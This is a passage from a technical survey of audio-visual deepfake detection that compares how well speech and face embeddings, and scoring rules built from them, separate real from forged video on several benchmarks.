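Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen (2025), in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?*, prove that with linear encoders, alignment loses information found in only one modality. They study satellite data, and their evidence from non-linear networks is mixed. On synthetic images, tighter alignment went with worse predictions, though weak alignment did almost no harm. On radar and optical images of forests, alignment made no difference to accuracy. They also model alignment as predicting one embedding from the other, which is closer to the student-teacher methods than to InfoNCE.

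### What survives in practice

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, measured how much information present in only one modality InfoNCE keeps. They trained one encoder on simple images and another on a list of each image's properties, such as shape, size and colour, with one property left off the list. They then trained a linear classifier to recover the missing property from the image embeddings. The classifier reduced uncertainty about the property by between 7% and 77%, where 0% would mean the loss had removed it. Object colour survived fairly well in both datasets that included it (54% and 69%), while the reduction for shape was 77% in one dataset and 9% in another.

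Deeper encoders and higher temperatures removed more of the information found in only one modality. Almudévar and colleagues also added a loss term that penalises this information. When the temperature was learned during training, it fell as the penalty grew, and much of the information remained. None of these experiments involved speech, but they make it unsafe to assume that an audio-visual network has either discarded or kept a generator's fingerprints.

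What counts as shared also depends on the training pairs, as *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) points out for contrastive learning in general. Nagrani, Chung and colleagues (2020) examined this for faces and voices in *Disentangled Speech Embeddings using Cross-modal Self-supervision*. Their network produces two embeddings for each stream, one for content, trained with negatives from the same clip, and one for identity, trained with negatives from other clips. They then tested how often each embedding picked the right partner from 30 candidates, where guessing scores 3.3%.

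| Embedding | Picking the right moment | Picking the right speaker | Error in matching face to voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (same-clip negatives) | 46.7% | 8.5% | 45.7% |
| Identity (other-clip negatives) | 19.3% | 48.2% | 23.1% |

The last column gives the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false matches are as common as missed ones; guessing gives 50%. The content embedding is close to useless for identity, as expected from the cancellation argument for same-clip negatives, but the identity embedding still holds a lot of information about what the person is saying. An extra loss that penalised this leftover content cut the identity embedding's score on moments to 12.0% and its matching error to 18.9%. *Learnable PINs* (2018) describes a simpler remedy for identity embeddings, which is to take the face in each positive pair from a random moment of the clip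 so that the words and expression of the moment can't help with matching.

### Which embeddings can support a match

Boldisor and colleagues ran the most direct test of this on deepfakes. They froze ready-made embeddings and used 45,000 real clips to train only the small alignment network that Smeu and colleagues had designed. The network, loss and clips stayed the same throughout, so any difference in the results comes from the embeddings.

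The sound embeddings came from either AV-HuBERT or Wav2Vec2, a speech model trained on 436,000 hours of multilingual audio without images. The picture embeddings came from either AV-HuBERT, which takes a crop of the lips and uses the whole clip, or CLIP, which was trained to match still images with captions and here processes one full frame at a time. The table gives the AUC for each pairing.

| Sound embedding | Picture embedding | FakeAVCeleb | AV-Deepfake1M |
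|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT | AV-HuBERT | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Wav2Vec2 | AV-HuBERT | 94.6% | 86.5% |
| AV-HuBERT | CLIP | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| Wav2Vec2 | CLIP | 21.7% | 49.7% |
| AV-HuBERT, untrained | AV-HuBERT, untrained | 50.3% | 50.0% |

Replacing the sound embedding with one from Wav2Vec2, which never trained on faces, lowers performance by only a point or two, but replacing the picture embedding makes the detector fail. Apparently any good representation of the speech works on the audio side, as long as the picture embedding captures what the lips are saying.

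CLIP embeddings contain general evidence of forgery. A linear classifier on them, trained on labelled clips from AV-Deepfake1M, reaches 95.2% on FakeAVCeleb. But they contain nothing that ties a frame to the sound at that instant. Neighbouring frames also tend to have similar embeddings, which makes it hard to pick the true match out of 30 neighbours.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate speech content, because CLIP differs from AV-HuBERT in its crop, its use of single frames and its training data. The untrained AV-HuBERT in the last row has the same lip crop and access to the whole clip as the trained one but scores at chance, so crop and context aren't enough by themselves. A fairer comparison would be with a network trained on video of lips without any speech.

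The alignment network's result of 21.7% means that it rated fakes as better matched than real clips nearly four times in five. Reversing the score would give 78.3%, but a developer with no fakes would have no reason to reverse it, and the same pairing performs at chance on AV-Deepfake1M. The cause is unclear, but without speech information the score probably reflects some other difference between the real and fake clips in FakeAVCeleb.

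Two features of the test make the good pairings look better than they are. Boldisor and colleagues kept only fakes with both the audio and the video altered, so the 96.3% does not cover face swaps that keep their original sound. The real training clips came from AV-Deepfake1M, which draws on VoxCeleb2, as FakeAVCeleb does, so the real test clips look and sound much like the training footage.

In a second experiment using only real footage, a network was trained to predict each frame's embedding from the frames before it, without comparing sound and picture. On AV-Deepfake1M, AV-HuBERT's sound embeddings alone scored 90.6%, against 56.6% for Wav2Vec2 and 46.1% for AV-HuBERT's picture embeddings. Adding the picture embeddings to AV-HuBERT's sound embeddings lowered the score to 84.5%, but on FakeAVCeleb it raised the score from 80.5% to 91.2%. The embeddings that work best for matching sound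 to picture are therefore not always the best for detecting a forgery within one stream.

The amount of the clip an embedding draws on also matters. In *SpeechForensics*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared AV-HuBERT with a network that takes five frames at a time. They tested both on FaceForensics++, a collection of face swaps and transferred facial movements, with the videos paired with their original sound. AV-HuBERT averaged 97.6% AUC and the five-frame network 88.7%. On the FaceSwap clips, the hardest group for both, they scored 91.1% and 74.9%. The researchers attribute the gap to speech content being harder to forge coherently over a whole sentence than a plausible mouth shape is at each instant. The two networks also differ in design and training, so context may not explain all of the gap.

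### Layers, edited words and agreement between models

The AV-HuBERT that Boldisor and colleagues used has 24 transformer layers, each of which processes the output of the one below. They compared the sound and picture embeddings from every layer by cosine similarity and used the result to score AV-Deepfake1M. The AUC levels off from about layer 7, peaks at 68.6% at layer 9, dips slightly at layer 22 and ends at 67.1%. Speech information that the two streams share is apparently present from the early layers onward. But no layer does well, and the test is crude because it averages the similarity over the clip, which dilutes an edit of one or two words.

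The choice of layer can matter more in models trained on sound alone. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) reports that, across 11 models, phonetic and word content concentrates in different layers, in a pattern that depends on the training objective. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) reports that phoneme accuracy peaks in the late middle layers of wav2vec 2.0, while HuBERT-family models maintain their best accuracy through the final layer. Boldisor and colleagues used the final layer of wav2vec 2.0, so an earlier one might have narrowed the small gap between it and AV-HuBERT.

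Their next test was whether the embeddings react at the right moment. They trained a linear classifier on each kind of embedding, using clips labelled only as real or fake, and scored a clip as

s = log Σₜ exp(w · φₜ)

where φₜ is the embedding of frame t and w is the classifier's list of weights. The formula comes close to taking the maximum over frames, so one very suspicious frame is enough to make a clip suspicious. The term w · φₜ is then a score for each frame, although nobody told the classifier which frames were fake. For every fake in the AV-Deepfake1M test set, Boldisor and colleagues calculated how well these scores separated the edited frames from the genuine ones, as an AUC, and averaged the results.

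For most embeddings, this score was close to the score for classifying whole clips, so the classifiers were largely reacting to the edits. It fell sharply for untrained networks, which do well on some datasets by other means, and for FSFM, a model that learned to reconstruct faces. In the plotted examples, audio models also reacted to the silence at the start of a clip, and Wav2Vec2 picked out the joins between real and generated speech. AV-HuBERT's visual embeddings gave the cleanest scores, while CLIP's were the noisiest and often reacted to blurred frames. The result establishes that the embeddings contain evidence of short edits, but the classifiers were trained on labelled fakes, so an alignment score learned only from real footage need not peak in the same places.

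They also examined which parts of the picture a CLIP-based classifier responds to, using a dataset in which people had clicked on the flaws they noticed. People mostly clicked on eyes and lips. In the examples shown, the classifier's strongest response was mostly on the forehead, which is useful for detecting a face swap but not for judging speech.

Boldisor and colleagues trained a classifier on each embedding using AV-Deepfake1M, ran them all on FakeAVCeleb, and calculated the correlations between their predictions. Most were weak to moderate. The strongest were between audio models. The correlation between CLIP and VideoMAE, which learned to fill in missing patches of general video, was weaker. Predictions from AV-HuBERT's visual embeddings correlated more with those from the audio models than with those from the other visual models.

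Accuracy could explain part of this, since accurate detectors tend to agree with each other, and the audio models were nearly perfect here. But CLIP was about as accurate as AV-HuBERT's picture embeddings (95.2% and 95.5%), and the two still agreed less. Boldisor and colleagues give the likeliest explanation, which is that AV-HuBERT trained on lips and sound together, so its picture embeddings describe speech more than appearance. Combining models that disagree usually helped, but VideoMAE gained more from CLIP than from AV-HuBERT's picture embeddings, even though it agreed more with CLIP.

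### Speech, identity and emotion in AV-HuBERT

Papadopoulos and Harte (2025), in *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, tested how well visemes can be identified from AV-HuBERT's embeddings. They froze the smaller, 12-layer version, which had been further trained for speech recognition, and trained a small classifier to assign its embeddings to one of 14 classes, including silence. The classifier was right 93.3% of the time with clean sound and picture, 84.8% with heavy background chatter added, and 69.5% with the picture alone.

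Adding clean sound to the picture helps identify some visemes much more than others. For f and v, where the teeth touch the lip, it raised the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that balances misses against false alarms) by only 0.06 on average. The gain was 0.34 for the class containing k, g, n, l and h, which are made mostly out of sight, and about 0.4 for the vowel in "bird", though that vowel was also rare in the data. Four of the seven vowel classes gained more than 0.3, compared with two of the six consonant classes. A change from "cat" to "hat" stays within one class, so it is likely to go undetected, just as "bat" to "pat" does.

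The embeddings contain information about more than speech. In *AV-SUPERB*, Tseng, Berry and colleagues (2023) froze the smaller AV-HuBERT and trained light classifiers on a learned mixture of its layers. They repeated the tests on a version further trained for lip reading on LRS3. The AV-HuBERT in the Smeu and Boldisor detectors also had this kind of training.

| Task | Input | AV-HuBERT | After lip-reading training |
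|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, character errors (lower is better) | Sound | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| | Picture | 50.9% | 35.5% |
| Same speaker or not, equal error rate (lower is better) | Sound | 14.5% | 22.4% |
| | Picture | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| Emotion, one of four (higher is better) | Sound | 58.5% | 53.9% |
| | Picture | 26.6% | 32.7% |

AV-HuBERT identifies speakers from a crop of the mouth better than any other model Tseng and colleagues tested, although it wasn't trained to do so. One reason is that its training has no negatives from the same clip, which would cancel identity out. *Learning Lip-Based Audio-Visual Speaker Embeddings with AV-HuBERT* (2022) offers another reason: models of this type hold rich speaker information, especially in their earlier layers, and may use it to work out the phonemes later on. A frozen AV-HuBERT therefore doesn't give pure speech embeddings, and a detector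 trained on them can learn who is in the fakes as well as what is wrong with them. The alignment network is safer, because its negatives all come from the same clip.

The picture embeddings contain almost no information about emotion. They score 26.6% on emotion recognition, barely above the 25% expected from guessing and below the 35.8% that Tseng and colleagues got from a simple hand-made description of edges in the image. A detector that relies on these embeddings would probably miss a fake that puts an angry voice over a calm face, as long as the lips matched the words. The low score may be partly due to the crop, which leaves out the eyes and brows, and partly due to the test material, which is acted dialogue.

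Lip-reading training improves the visual embeddings for speech but badly degrades the audio embeddings. This may be one reason why Wav2Vec2 could replace AV-HuBERT's audio embeddings with so little loss in performance.

### Checks before relying on an embedding

A check of the embeddings starts with which version of the network is in use, what extra training it had, and which layer the embeddings come from, since each of these changed the results above. The next step is to test whether the picture embedding records speech at all, using a small viseme classifier on transcribed real clips. Results should be given for each class, because an average hides the sounds that the embedding misses. An untrained copy of the same network should go through the same test as a control, because a trained network can score below an untrained one. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information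 in self-supervised speech representations* reports this for speaker accuracy in the later layers of wav2vec 2.0.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a successful probe shows only that a feature can be extracted from the embedding, not how much the feature contributes to it, and that the accuracies of probes for different features aren't comparable. The alignment score itself is therefore worth testing. A developer can shift the sound of real clips by known amounts, or swap in another sentence by the same speaker, and check that the score drops. This test needs no fakes and would have exposed the CLIP pairings at once.

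A score that passes the shift test could still depend on compression traces. *Sparse in Space and Time* (Iashin, Xie and colleagues, 2022) recommends ruling this out by running the start-time test, described earlier, on the training files.

The real footage a detector is used on also has to resemble its training footage. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Talking to Singing*, ran the alignment detector of Smeu and colleagues on people singing. Singers stretch vowels and follow a rhythm, and music often covers the voice. The scores of real and fake videos overlapped by 26.4% on talking clips but 77.6% on singing clips, where no threshold could separate them well. Dubbed interviews, other languages and heavy accents may cause similar trouble. A few hundred genuine clips of each kind are enough to check whether they score like the training footage.

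Real clips alone aren't enough, as the 21.7% result shows. Before deployment, a developer needs at least a small set of fakes of each expected type to confirm that the score moves in the right direction.

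## Turning embeddings into a score without training on fakes

The embeddings represent each frame of a clip as two lists of numbers, one for the sound and one for the picture, but the user wants one fakeness score for the whole clip. A developer with only real footage can compare the lists directly, train a small network to compare them, or model how the match varies over time. The developer must also decide how far to let the sound shift in time relative to the picture before the comparison, and how to combine a few hundred frame scores into one. These two decisions can change the results as much as which of the three methods is used.

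### Comparing the embeddings directly

The simplest detector is FACTOR, which Reiss, Cavia and Hoshen (2023), in *Detecting Deepfakes Without Seeing Any*, present as a form of fact checking. A fake comes with a claim, here that the sound and the picture record the same event, and generators don't yet make that claim quite true. FACTOR takes a sound embedding aₜ and a picture embedding vₜ for each frame t from AV-HuBERT and calculates their cosine similarity:

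sₜ = (vₜ · aₜ) / (|vₜ| |aₜ|)

The cosine similarity of the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. FACTOR then takes the 3rd percentile of the similarities across the clip, which is about the sixth-lowest in an 8-second clip of 200 frames. A low value makes the clip suspect.

This involves no training beyond AV-HuBERT's own, because AV-HuBERT already learned to assign sound and picture to the same clusters. Even so, FACTOR's average AUC over the FakeAVCeleb categories with altered video was 97.4%, against 94.5% for the system of Feng and colleagues. Moving the cut-off between 0% and 90% lowered AUC by about two points at most. But the fakes in that test have altered lips throughout, so almost any frame can provide evidence, and the cut-off may still matter for short edits.

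SpeechForensics, the detector of Liang and colleagues, also compares AV-HuBERT embeddings by cosine similarity, but it averages over all frames and allows for a constant lag between sound and picture, which is common in genuine recordings. It tries every shift δ from 15 frames early to 15 frames late (0.6 seconds each way) and keeps the best average:

S = max over δ of (1/T) Σₜ cos(vₜ, aₜ₊δ)

where T is the number of frames. Suppose the sound of a genuine interview is three frames late. The average similarity might be 0.3 with no shift and 0.7 with a shift of three frames. FACTOR would judge the clip in its unshifted state, and SpeechForensics would judge it after the correction.

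Where a shift runs past the end of the clip, SpeechForensics fills the gap with zeros but still divides by T, which lowers the scores of short clips with long lags the most. For example, a clip with a similarity of 0.7 at a shift of 15 frames scores 0.49 if it lasts two seconds and 0.67 if it lasts 16 seconds.

*Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) arranges such similarities in a matrix covering different time offsets, with the frame-by-frame matches on the main diagonal. With picture time on one axis and sound time on the other, a constant lag appears as a bright line parallel to the diagonal.

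Liang and colleagues also tried letting the lag vary within a clip, using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one sequence to fit another as closely as possible. AUC fell from 97.6% to 93.7% on FaceForensics++ and from 99.0% to 98.7% on FakeAVCeleb. They suggest that the lag varies more in fakes than in real clips, so flexible alignment removes the errors the detector relies on. Flexibility that helps genuine clips also helps forgeries, so the developer has to find an amount that helps the genuine clips more. With a constant shift, results improved as the window widened to about 31 positions, or 15 frames either way.

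Longer clips also improved accuracy, which kept rising as clips grew from one second to 16 seconds on face swaps made with FaceSwap and expression transfers made with Face2Face. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that forged speech is inconsistent over long stretches. Part of the gain may be statistical, since an average over 25 frames varies a lot by chance, and choosing the best of 31 such averages favours lucky matches.

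Training AV-HuBERT on more footage improved detection more than enlarging the network did. On FaceForensics++, doubling the layers from 12 to 24 raised AUC from 95.3% to 95.7% with LRS3 as the only training footage. Adding VoxCeleb2 to the larger network's training raised it to 97.6%. The method also works with embeddings from VATLM, a similar network that also trains on text, scoring 97.1%.

### A score that a generator has already beaten

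Low similarity between audio and visual embeddings indicates forgery only if forgers have not optimised for high similarity. When Liang and colleagues compared a five-frame version of SpeechForensics with the full one, the five-frame version did well on FaceForensics++, but its AUC on the Wav2Lip fakes in FakeAVCeleb was 0.1%. Nearly every fake scored as better matched than nearly every real clip. Wav2Lip was trained against a network that scores lip-sync over a similarly short window, so its mouth movements score higher on this kind of measure than real ones do. AV-HuBERT embeddings, which draw on the whole clip, gave an AUC of 100% on the same fakes.

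Reiss and colleagues found a milder case of this with still images. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures from captions, and measured how well each picture matched its caption. The fakes tended to match better than real photographs when scored with CLIP (AUC around 30%), but worse when scored with BLIP2, another network trained on images and text (AUC around 60%). Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text embeddings, and Reiss and colleagues think it overfits to them. Subtracting the CLIP score from the BLIP2 score raised the AUC to 79.2%.

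Choosing an embedding is therefore partly a guess about what forgers will train against. AV-HuBERT is freely available, and a developer of lip-sync software could use the similarity of its embeddings as a training signal. FACTOR and SpeechForensics got their high scores on fakes whose makers had not done this.

### Which frames count, and how far the sound may slide

Boldisor and colleagues wrote FACTOR and SpeechForensics as two settings of one formula:

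s = min over δ of pool over t of (−cos(aₜ, vₜ₊δ))

The minus sign turns similarity into fakeness, so a higher s means a more suspect clip. "Pool" is any rule that combines the frame scores into one number. FACTOR uses the 97th percentile of fakeness, which is the 3rd percentile of similarity, with no shift. SpeechForensics uses the average, with shifts of up to 15 frames.

The rule for pooling frame similarities into a clip score can change which clip looks more suspicious. Suppose a six-frame clip has one edited frame and similarities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.70. A genuine clip of someone who mumbles has a similarity of 0.65 in every frame. Averaging ranks the genuine clip as more suspicious, while comparing the lowest similarities, 0.2 and 0.65, ranks the two correctly.

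Now suppose the genuine clip also has one bad frame, with a similarity of 0.1, perhaps because the speaker's hand passes in front of her mouth. The worst-frame rule then ranks the genuine clip as more suspicious than the edited one. Real footage from the internet has many such frames.

Boldisor and colleagues tested six pooling rules on AV-HuBERT embeddings, with and without the shift. The table gives the AUC. The rules in the first four rows depend on the whole clip or its worst frames, and those in the last two depend on the best-matched frames. The table omits FakeAVCeleb because every combination scored between 98% and 100% on it.

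| Pooling rule | AV-Deepfake1M, no shift | AV-Deepfake1M, shift | Deepfake-Eval-2024, no shift | Deepfake-Eval-2024, shift | AVLips, no shift | AVLips, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 65.3% | 68.1% | 62.7% | 75.6% | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| Worst frame | 76.8% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 64.9% | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| Log-sum-exp | 76.8% | 76.9% | 60.8% | 64.4% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| 97th percentile of fakeness | 75.0% | 80.0% | 61.4% | 68.8% | 95.4% | 93.0% |
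| Best frame | 58.1% | 56.1% | 66.3% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 3rd percentile of fakeness | 59.9% | 58.6% | 63.9% | 75.7% | 95.4% | 96.4% |

On AV-Deepfake1M, where the forger changes a word or two, the 97th percentile scores 80.0% and the average 68.1% when both use the shift. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the average does better, at 75.6% against 68.8%. Boldisor and colleagues attribute the reversal to the genuine videos, which come from social media, are imperfectly synchronised and may contain only a few strongly aligned stretches. Searching for a good match anywhere therefore suits these videos better than searching for a bad one.

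That test had 70 genuine segments, so a gap of seven points is close to the margin of error. But the reversal is probably real, because all the rules ran on the same segments and, with the shift, the AUC rises fairly steadily from the worst-frame rule to the rules that depend on the best frames.

The shift raises the average by 13 points on Deepfake-Eval-2024, where many people and programs have handled the clips, but lowers it by two points on AVLips, probably because some of the fakes there have a constant lag, which the shift removes.

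The log-sum-exp rule, log Σₜ exp(sₜ), acts as a smooth maximum only if the frame scores are far enough apart, and cosines are too close together. For the six-frame clip above, the plain formula gives log(5e^−0.8 + e^−0.2) = 1.12, and for the genuine clip at 0.65 throughout it gives log(6e^−0.65) = 1.14. It therefore ranks the genuine clip as more suspicious, as the average does. Multiplying the frame scores by the number of frames before applying the formula, then dividing the result by that number, gives −0.18 and −0.35, which puts the clips in the right order. Boldisor and colleagues scale their version by the clip's length, and it behaves almost exactly like the worst-frame rule in the table.

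Clip length affects the other rules as well. A longer clip has more chances to contain one bad frame, so its worst-frame score tends to be higher even if the clip is genuine. The plain log-sum-exp rises by log 2, or 0.69, when a clip doubles in length and nothing else changes. A percentile doesn't have this bias, but it can miss a short edit. The top 3% of a ten-second clip is seven or eight frames, about 0.3 seconds, but in a one-minute clip it is 45 frames, or 1.8 seconds. If the forger changed only one short word lasting 0.3 seconds, every edited frame in the longer clip may lie above the cut-off and have almost no effect on the score.

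A developer without labelled fakes cannot tell which row of the table is best for each kind of forgery, so the 80.0% and 75.6% are results for rules chosen with information that developer would not have. A detector could run an averaging rule and a worst-frame rule together and flag a clip if either score is unusual, but this would cause more false alarms. None of the four detectors covered here does this.

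A developer can, however, set the false-alarm rate using only real clips. If they score 1,000 genuine clips of the kind and length that users will upload, and set the threshold so that ten score above it, about 1% of similar genuine clips will trigger an alarm. Liang and colleagues found that a cosine of about 0.3 separated most real clips from six kinds of fake in their tests. That threshold applies to their average-with-shift rule and their footage, and they warn that long silences, background music and loud noise weaken the method.

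### Training a small network to compare the embeddings

AVH-Align, Smeu and colleagues' detector, replaces the cosine with a comparison learned from real clips. It scales each AV-HuBERT embedding to length 1, joins the sound embedding aᵢ to the picture embedding vⱼ, and passes the result through four layers. The first three output 512, 256 and 128 numbers, and the last outputs a single alignment score Φ(aᵢ, vⱼ). Training follows the method described earlier, with 30 neighbouring frames as candidates and 45,000 real clips. Another 5,000 real clips are used to decide when to stop training, so that choice doesn't depend on fakes either.

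AVH-Align scores a new clip using only the matching audio-visual pairs, computing −Φ(aₜ, vₜ) for each frame and pooling the results with the plain log-sum-exp. Unlike cosines, the network's outputs are unbounded, so they can differ enough between frames for log-sum-exp to act as a maximum.

Smeu and colleagues then changed one part at a time and measured the AUC on three test sets.

| Version | FakeAVCeleb | AV-Deepfake1M | AVLips |
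|---|---|---|---|
| Full AVH-Align | 94.6% | 85.9% | 86.3% |
| Embeddings not scaled to length 1 | 92.4% | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| 8,782 training clips instead of 45,000 | 89.1% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Average instead of log-sum-exp | 97.4% | 76.8% | 88.8% |
| AV-HuBERT trained on LRS3 only | 84.8% | 60.3% | 80.1% |
| One linear layer instead of four layers | 31.5% | 51.9% | 43.4% |

The linear layer fails because the audio term cancels out of the loss, as explained earlier. It learns a preference for certain video frames instead, and scores 31.5% on FakeAVCeleb because that preference happens to favour the fakes. The embeddings are not the cause, since a linear layer that Smeu and colleagues trained on labelled real and fake clips from FakeAVCeleb reached 99.6% on held-out clips from the same dataset. With labels, the loss compares one clip with another instead of frames that share the same sound,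 so the audio term does not cancel.

As the six-frame example suggests, average pooling is better when the forger has altered every frame, but nine points worse on AV-Deepfake1M.

Apart from the linear layer, AV-HuBERT's training footage makes the largest difference to AVH-Align. Without VoxCeleb2 in that footage, AVH-Align drops by almost 26 points on AV-Deepfake1M, whose clips come from VoxCeleb2. Smeu and colleagues tested whether this overlap explained the gain by using AVLips, which doesn't contain VoxCeleb2 clips. The version trained with VoxCeleb2 was still better there, so they concluded that its embeddings are simply stronger. But it was better by only six points, so familiarity with the footage could still explain part of the gains on other datasets. SpeechForensics, which compares the embeddings directly, depends less on VoxCeleb2 and lost only about two points on FakeAVCeleb without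 it.

Learning the comparison doesn't always help. In the results from Boldisor and colleagues described earlier, the same network scores 87.3% on AV-Deepfake1M, well above the 80.0% of the best direct rule, but its 96.3% on FakeAVCeleb is below every direct rule. On AVLips, the 86.3% that Smeu and colleagues report is also lower than any figure in the pooling table, although the two studies may not have used identical clips. A likely reason is that the network learns to tell a frame from its neighbours, which helps it find small slips in timing, while the cosine keeps whatever AV-HuBERT recorded about the speech, which is more useful when the whole clip is forged. The overlap in source footage noted earlier could also inflate the gain on AV-Deepfake1M.

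AVH-Align can also indicate where a clip was edited. On AV-Deepfake1M, its frame scores separated edited from genuine frames with an AUC of 77.7%. Some genuine stretches also score high, often just after an edit. Smeu and colleagues attribute this to the forger's software, which separates the sound from the picture and recombines them slightly out of sync. AV-HuBERT may also contribute, because each of its embeddings draws on the whole clip and can carry traces of an edit elsewhere.

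The detector doesn't search over time shifts between sound and picture. It learned to pick the correct frame over frames a few hundredths of a second away, so a genuine video whose sound is consistently late will seem slightly out of sync in every frame. A developer could add the search from SpeechForensics, since the network can score any pair of frames. *SAVe* (2026) instead keeps the alignment network unchanged and combines it with networks that look for flaws in the picture.

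### Learning how the delay behaves over time

AVAD (audio-visual anomaly detection), by Feng and colleagues, handles constant lags differently. It treats the lag itself as evidence and checks whether the sequence of lags is one that real footage produces.

A synchronisation network, trained on real clips, scores five frames of video against 0.2 seconds of sound. For each moment, AVAD compares the video with 31 pieces of sound, from 15 frames early to 15 frames late, and uses the softmax in the InfoNCE loss to turn the scores into a row of 31 probabilities, one for each delay. A second network, a small two-layer Transformer, reads the rows in order and predicts the next one. It trains on two-second stretches of real video (50 rows each) from clips that the synchronisation network did not train on. This separation is sensible because networks tend to make sharper predictions on their training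 clips than on new ones.

For a row x and its prediction x̂, the loss is

L = −Σⱼ xⱼ log x̂ⱼ

and the losses, added up over the clip, give the fakeness score. Suppose the sound in a genuine clip is always three frames late. After a few rows the Transformer might give a probability of 0.9 to a delay of three frames and share the remaining 0.1 among the other 30 delays. If the next row does put all its weight on three frames, the loss is −log 0.9 = 0.11. If the row jumps to seven frames early, the loss is −log(0.1/30) = 5.7, as much as about 54 steady rows. A constant delay therefore costs almost nothing, whatever its size, while an erratic one costs a great deal.

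If a row is spread evenly over all 31 delays because the speaker has paused or barely moves her lips, the loss is at least log 31 ≈ 3.4, even when the Transformer predicts the row perfectly. A genuine clip with long pauses may therefore score high.

Feng and colleagues compared this design with alternatives on FakeAVCeleb. The figures are averages over the four categories with altered video.

| What AVAD models | AUC | AP |
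|---|---|---|
| The likeliest delay at each frame, each frame on its own | 86.0% | 72.4% |
| The likeliest delay at each frame, in sequence | 86.6% | 80.0% |
| All 31 probabilities, predicting only the likeliest delay | 92.2% | 90.3% |
| All 31 probabilities, predicting all 31 | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| Internal values of the synchronisation network, sound and picture | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Internal values of the synchronisation network, picture only | 85.9% | 77.6% |

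The first row is Naive Bayes, a simple model that multiplies together how common each frame's delay is in real footage. It ignores the order of the frames, so in practice it only detects large offsets. It still gives an AUC of 86%, which suggests that many of these fakes are badly out of sync. Modelling the sequence of most likely delays raises the AUC by less than a point. Most of the gain comes from keeping the probabilities of all possible delays for each frame, which also capture the synchronisation network's confidence and which other delays are plausible. No model in the comparison uses all these probabilities but ignores frame order, so it is unclear how much of the final 94.5% comes from the sequence. The test split also has only 100 real clips.

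Detection improved as sequences lengthened from 10 rows to 60. Widening the range of delays also helped at first, but then stopped helping. Feng and colleagues suspect that a wide range spreads the probabilities thinly over many unlikely delays. Training the two networks on different combinations of LRS2 and LRS3 made little difference, and the average AUC over all the fake categories stayed between 89.0% and 90.6%.

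AVAD's synchronisation network uses a five-frame window, like the version of SpeechForensics that failed completely on Wav2Lip fakes. But AVAD scored 93.9% when Liang and colleagues ran it on the same fakes, so a short window does not by itself make a detector fail. A detector that flags any unusual pattern, rather than only poor matches, may still catch a fake whose audio and video match too well.

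Short edits are harder for AVAD to detect. Feng and colleagues replaced five-frame stretches of real clips with Wav2Lip output, and the frame losses located the altered frames with 92.0% top-5 accuracy. But when Smeu and colleagues tested AVAD on AV-Deepfake1M, it scored only 54.3%, little better than guessing. Finding the edit in a clip already known to be fake is easier than ranking that clip above a genuine one, and summing the losses over a whole clip lets ordinary variation hide a brief jump. Feng and colleagues also warn that AVAD is unsuited to forgeries that keep motion and sound in step, such as a change of appearance that leaves the mouth movements intact.

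### When the real footage changes

All of these scores measure how far a clip departs from a certain kind of genuine talking, so singing tests whether they work beyond talking. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the drop they had found on singing clips, described earlier, came from the singing or from the newer generators used to make those clips. They used one generator, MEMO, to make 500 talking and 500 singing fakes of the same people. AVH-Align scored 88.0% on the talking clips and 42.4% on the singing ones. AVAD scored 53.3% and 42.2%, so it was already close to guessing on the talking clips. Using the same generator for both sets leaves singing as the main cause of the drop.

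Liu and colleagues retrained AVH-Align on 1,500 real singing clips, which raised its AUC on their singing test from 37.4% to 63.5% but lowered its AUC on AVLips, where people talk, from 84.5% to 52.6%. The small amount of training footage may explain some of that 32-point fall, since Smeu and colleagues also lost a few points when they cut theirs to 8,782 clips, but it cannot account for all of it. Liu and colleagues did not report the obvious next test, a version trained on talking and singing together.

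T-AVFD is also trained on real talking clips, but it uses an embedding of the whole face in addition to the match between lips and sound. It learns to place real faces closer to phrases such as "a real human face" than to phrases describing a fake one. A small network then sets how much weight the face, the lips and the sound get in each clip. T-AVFD scored 80.2% on singing, but only 45.1% without the face embedding. On TalkingHeadBench, a set of talking fakes from newer generators, removing the face embedding lowered the score only from 93.0% to 90.9%. The match between lips and sound got most of the weight when people talked and almost none when they sang.

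## Checking whether the voice and face belong to the same person

A detector that checks timing finds little wrong with a face swap that keeps the original performance. The same can be true of voice conversion, which makes one person's recorded speech sound like another person's and may leave its rhythm unchanged. But both forgeries change who appears to be speaking. If a forger puts a senator's face on an actor's performance and keeps the actor's voice, a detector can compare the face and voice in the clip with genuine footage of the senator. Without such footage, it can only estimate whether a voice like that plausibly goes with a face like that, which is much harder.

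### Contrastive training on identity

To learn identity instead of timing, a network needs different training pairs. Positive pairs are segments of the same person, and negative pairs are segments of different people. The segments in a positive pair should come from different videos, because two segments of one interview share a room and a microphone, which the network could use to match them. Training then favours features that stay the same across a person's videos, such as voice, face shape and habits of movement.

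The best-known detector of this kind is POI-Forensics, which Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection*, trained only on real videos from VoxCeleb2. They used 4,608 people for training and 512 for validation, and left out the 500 people who appear in FakeAVCeleb. One network turns three seconds of face, as 25 cropped frames, into an embedding of 256 numbers. A separate network does the same for the spectrogram of the voice. For a segment c, the loss is

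L(c) = −log [ Σ₊ exp(S(c, k)) / Σₖ exp(S(c, k)) ], with S(c, k) = −|x(c) − x(k)|² / τ

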